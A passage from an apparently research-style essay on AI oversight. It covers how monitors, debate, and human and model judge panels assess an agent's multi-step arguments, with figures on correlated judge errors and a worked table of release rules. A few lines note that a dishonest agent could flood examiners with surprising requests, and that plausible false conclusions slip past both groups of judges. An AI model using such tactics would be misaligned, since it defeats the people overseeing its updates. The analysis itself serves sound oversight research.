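The monitor's main weakness is that it doesn't combine posts. Only 38.8% of the true claims had at least one post that the classifier labelled direct proof, compared with 6.3% of the rumours. A staged argument spreads its support over many steps, so the monitor would probably flag the agent's twenty steps whether or not they were sound. It would be more useful on a single step. If the agent says that a scan found no login code, the monitor could look for an entry in the scan's log that records this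 result. Someone would still have to confirm that the log is genuine, because the monitor only assesses what a statement would prove if it were accurate.

### Panels and votes

A company that doesn't trust one judge can combine the answers of several. Carro and colleagues took people who had separately judged the same debate, put them into 72 groups of three, and combined each group's answers. When votes were weighted in proportion to each voter's confidence, 33 groups (45.8%) were correct before the debate and 47 (65.3%) after it. With simple majority votes, accuracy was 43.1% before and 62.5% after.

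Most of that improvement came from the debate. Of the 216 people in the groups, 19.9% changed from a wrong answer to a right one and 6.9% changed from right to wrong, so individual accuracy rose by 13 percentage points. Group accuracy rose by 19 points, so voting accounted for about six. Weighting votes by confidence instead of counting them equally made a difference of only two groups out of 72.

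In another part of the study, people read a debate and then discussed it in small groups for 3 to 10 minutes. Discussion did not improve their accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%, but their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. A company should therefore collect its reviewers' votes before they talk to one another.

No panel method significantly improved the overall accuracy of model judges, and seven judges did no better than three. Requiring three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to agree lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0% during the discussion, mainly because panels with a correct majority gave up right answers. The starting accuracy was low because the researchers had again told some judges to hold false beliefs.

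When all three judges were copies of the same model, a lone correct judge gave way 25.8% of the time and a lone mistaken one 17.7% of the time. The evidence for this difference is weak, since an analysis that allowed for the judges' confidence found no significant difference. In panels of different models the pattern reversed, with 18.7% of correct minorities giving way and 25.8% of mistaken ones. Discussion raised the accuracy of mixed panels of seven from 58.3% to 64.3%. Those judges differed in both their underlying models and their assigned personalities, so either could explain the improvement.

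In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) also found little benefit from panels. They had small models mark solutions with the correct answers available. The best single judge was right 89.55% of the time, and majority votes among three of the top judges added only 0.06 points. Letting judges debate the verdict lowered accuracy in every arrangement the researchers tried.

### How many independent opinions a panel contains

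Voting works well when judges make different mistakes. If three people are each right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 65% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, a vote is no better than one person's opinion. Hu and colleagues found that majority votes still accepted more than half of the rumours, because every voter had read the same posts.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measures this overlap. The errors of its nine model judges had an average correlation, r, of 0.39, where 0 would mean that the errors were unrelated and 1 that they were identical. A standard formula converts a panel of k judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

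effective judges = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

For the nine models, this gives about 2.2. Adding judges with the same correlation hardly helps, and a hundred would give only about 2.5. All nine models were wrong together on 51 questions (5.1%), whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten AI judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, even when all ten agreed. Choosing models from different families, changing the style of the prompt or varying the random seed used in training did not remove the errors they shared. A company therefore can't assume that models from several developers will make up for one another's mistakes.

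People share errors too. In half of Carro and colleagues' human groups, most members began with a false belief about the general subject. Debate raised the accuracy of these groups' weighted votes from 19.4% to only 44.4%. A report from one engineer who watched the network traffic is better evidence than another vote from a manager who only read the agent's description of the update.

### Surprising truths

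A serious objection to asking judges about the conclusion alone is that people use debate and AI advisers for questions they can't answer unaided. If the manager needs the twenty steps because she can't tell by herself whether an update is safe, her unaided opinion shouldn't overrule them. A company that let a fresh judge veto any conclusion that seemed wrong would reject the arguments it could learn most from, just as Hobbes would have rejected Euclid's theorem if he had judged it without the proof.

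Carro and colleagues' results show that such a veto could block corrections. Of 92 people who read a debate and then judged alone, 23 changed their answers, 19 of them from wrong to right. Holding everyone to their first view would have prevented 4 mistakes but blocked 19 corrections. Among the 80 people who heard a consultant, 16 changed to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one, so a veto would have made almost no difference to the number of correct answers. The case for a veto is therefore weaker when an opponent has already tested the argument.

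Whether a veto is reasonable also depends on how much harm a mistaken one does. A veto that is often wrong is still reasonable if it leads only to an unnecessary security test, but it would be much harder to defend if it withheld an effective medicine from patients.

But if the twenty steps favour release and a fresh judge opposes it, the company can have someone examine the case more closely rather than treat either judgement as final. The fresh judge might say that templates sometimes load files from other servers. The examiner can ask the agent which step rules this out and, if none does, watch the network traffic. If the fresh judge had instead wrongly assumed that the test examines layout files, the examiner would side with the agent.

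### What happens when the judgements disagree

Suppose 1,000 updates, 500 safe and 500 unsafe, come up for release without the test. Managers who hear the steps approve 400 of the safe updates and 350 of the unsafe ones. Fresh judges who hear only the conclusion approve 100 of the safe updates and 50 of the unsafe ones. Assume that the managers' mistakes are independent of the judges' within each set of 500, and that a closer examination is right 90% of the time.

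| Rule | Unsafe updates approved | Safe updates refused | Examinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the managers who heard the steps | 350 | 100 | 0 |
| Follow the fresh judges | 50 | 400 | 0 |
| Approve only if both do | 35 | 420 | 0 |
| Examine every disagreement | 68 | 114 | 670 |
| Examine every update | 50 | 50 | 1,000 |

Requiring both approvals stops the largest number of unsafe updates, but it also refuses 84% of the safe ones. Examining disagreements instead approves 33 more unsafe updates and avoids refusing 306 safe ones. Which rule is better depends on how much worse it is to release an unsafe update than to test a safe one unnecessarily.

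Examining disagreements also takes a lot of work, because these fresh judges know so little. They approve 20% of the safe updates and 10% of the unsafe ones, so they disagree with the managers about two thirds of the time. A dishonest agent could make this worse by submitting so many surprising requests that the examiners have to rush.

A good trial on a copy of the system would help much more than a fresh opinion. If the trial passed 95% of safe updates and 10% of unsafe ones, the company could ignore the twenty-step argument and rely on the trial, approving 50 unsafe updates and refusing only 25 safe ones. The objection holds in such cases. But the company would still need arguments for questions that no practical trial can settle, such as whether a fault might appear only after a year of use.

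Examining disagreements can't catch a mistake that both groups make. In the example, both approve 35 unsafe updates, and nobody looks at those again. If the managers' 350 included all 50 unsafe updates that the fresh judges approve, total unsafe approvals would rise from 68 to 80. A false conclusion that people already find plausible is the easiest to get past both groups. The company should therefore also examine a random sample of the updates that both approve. Examining one in ten would add about a dozen cases to the 670, and over several rounds it would show roughly how many unsafe updates were getting through.
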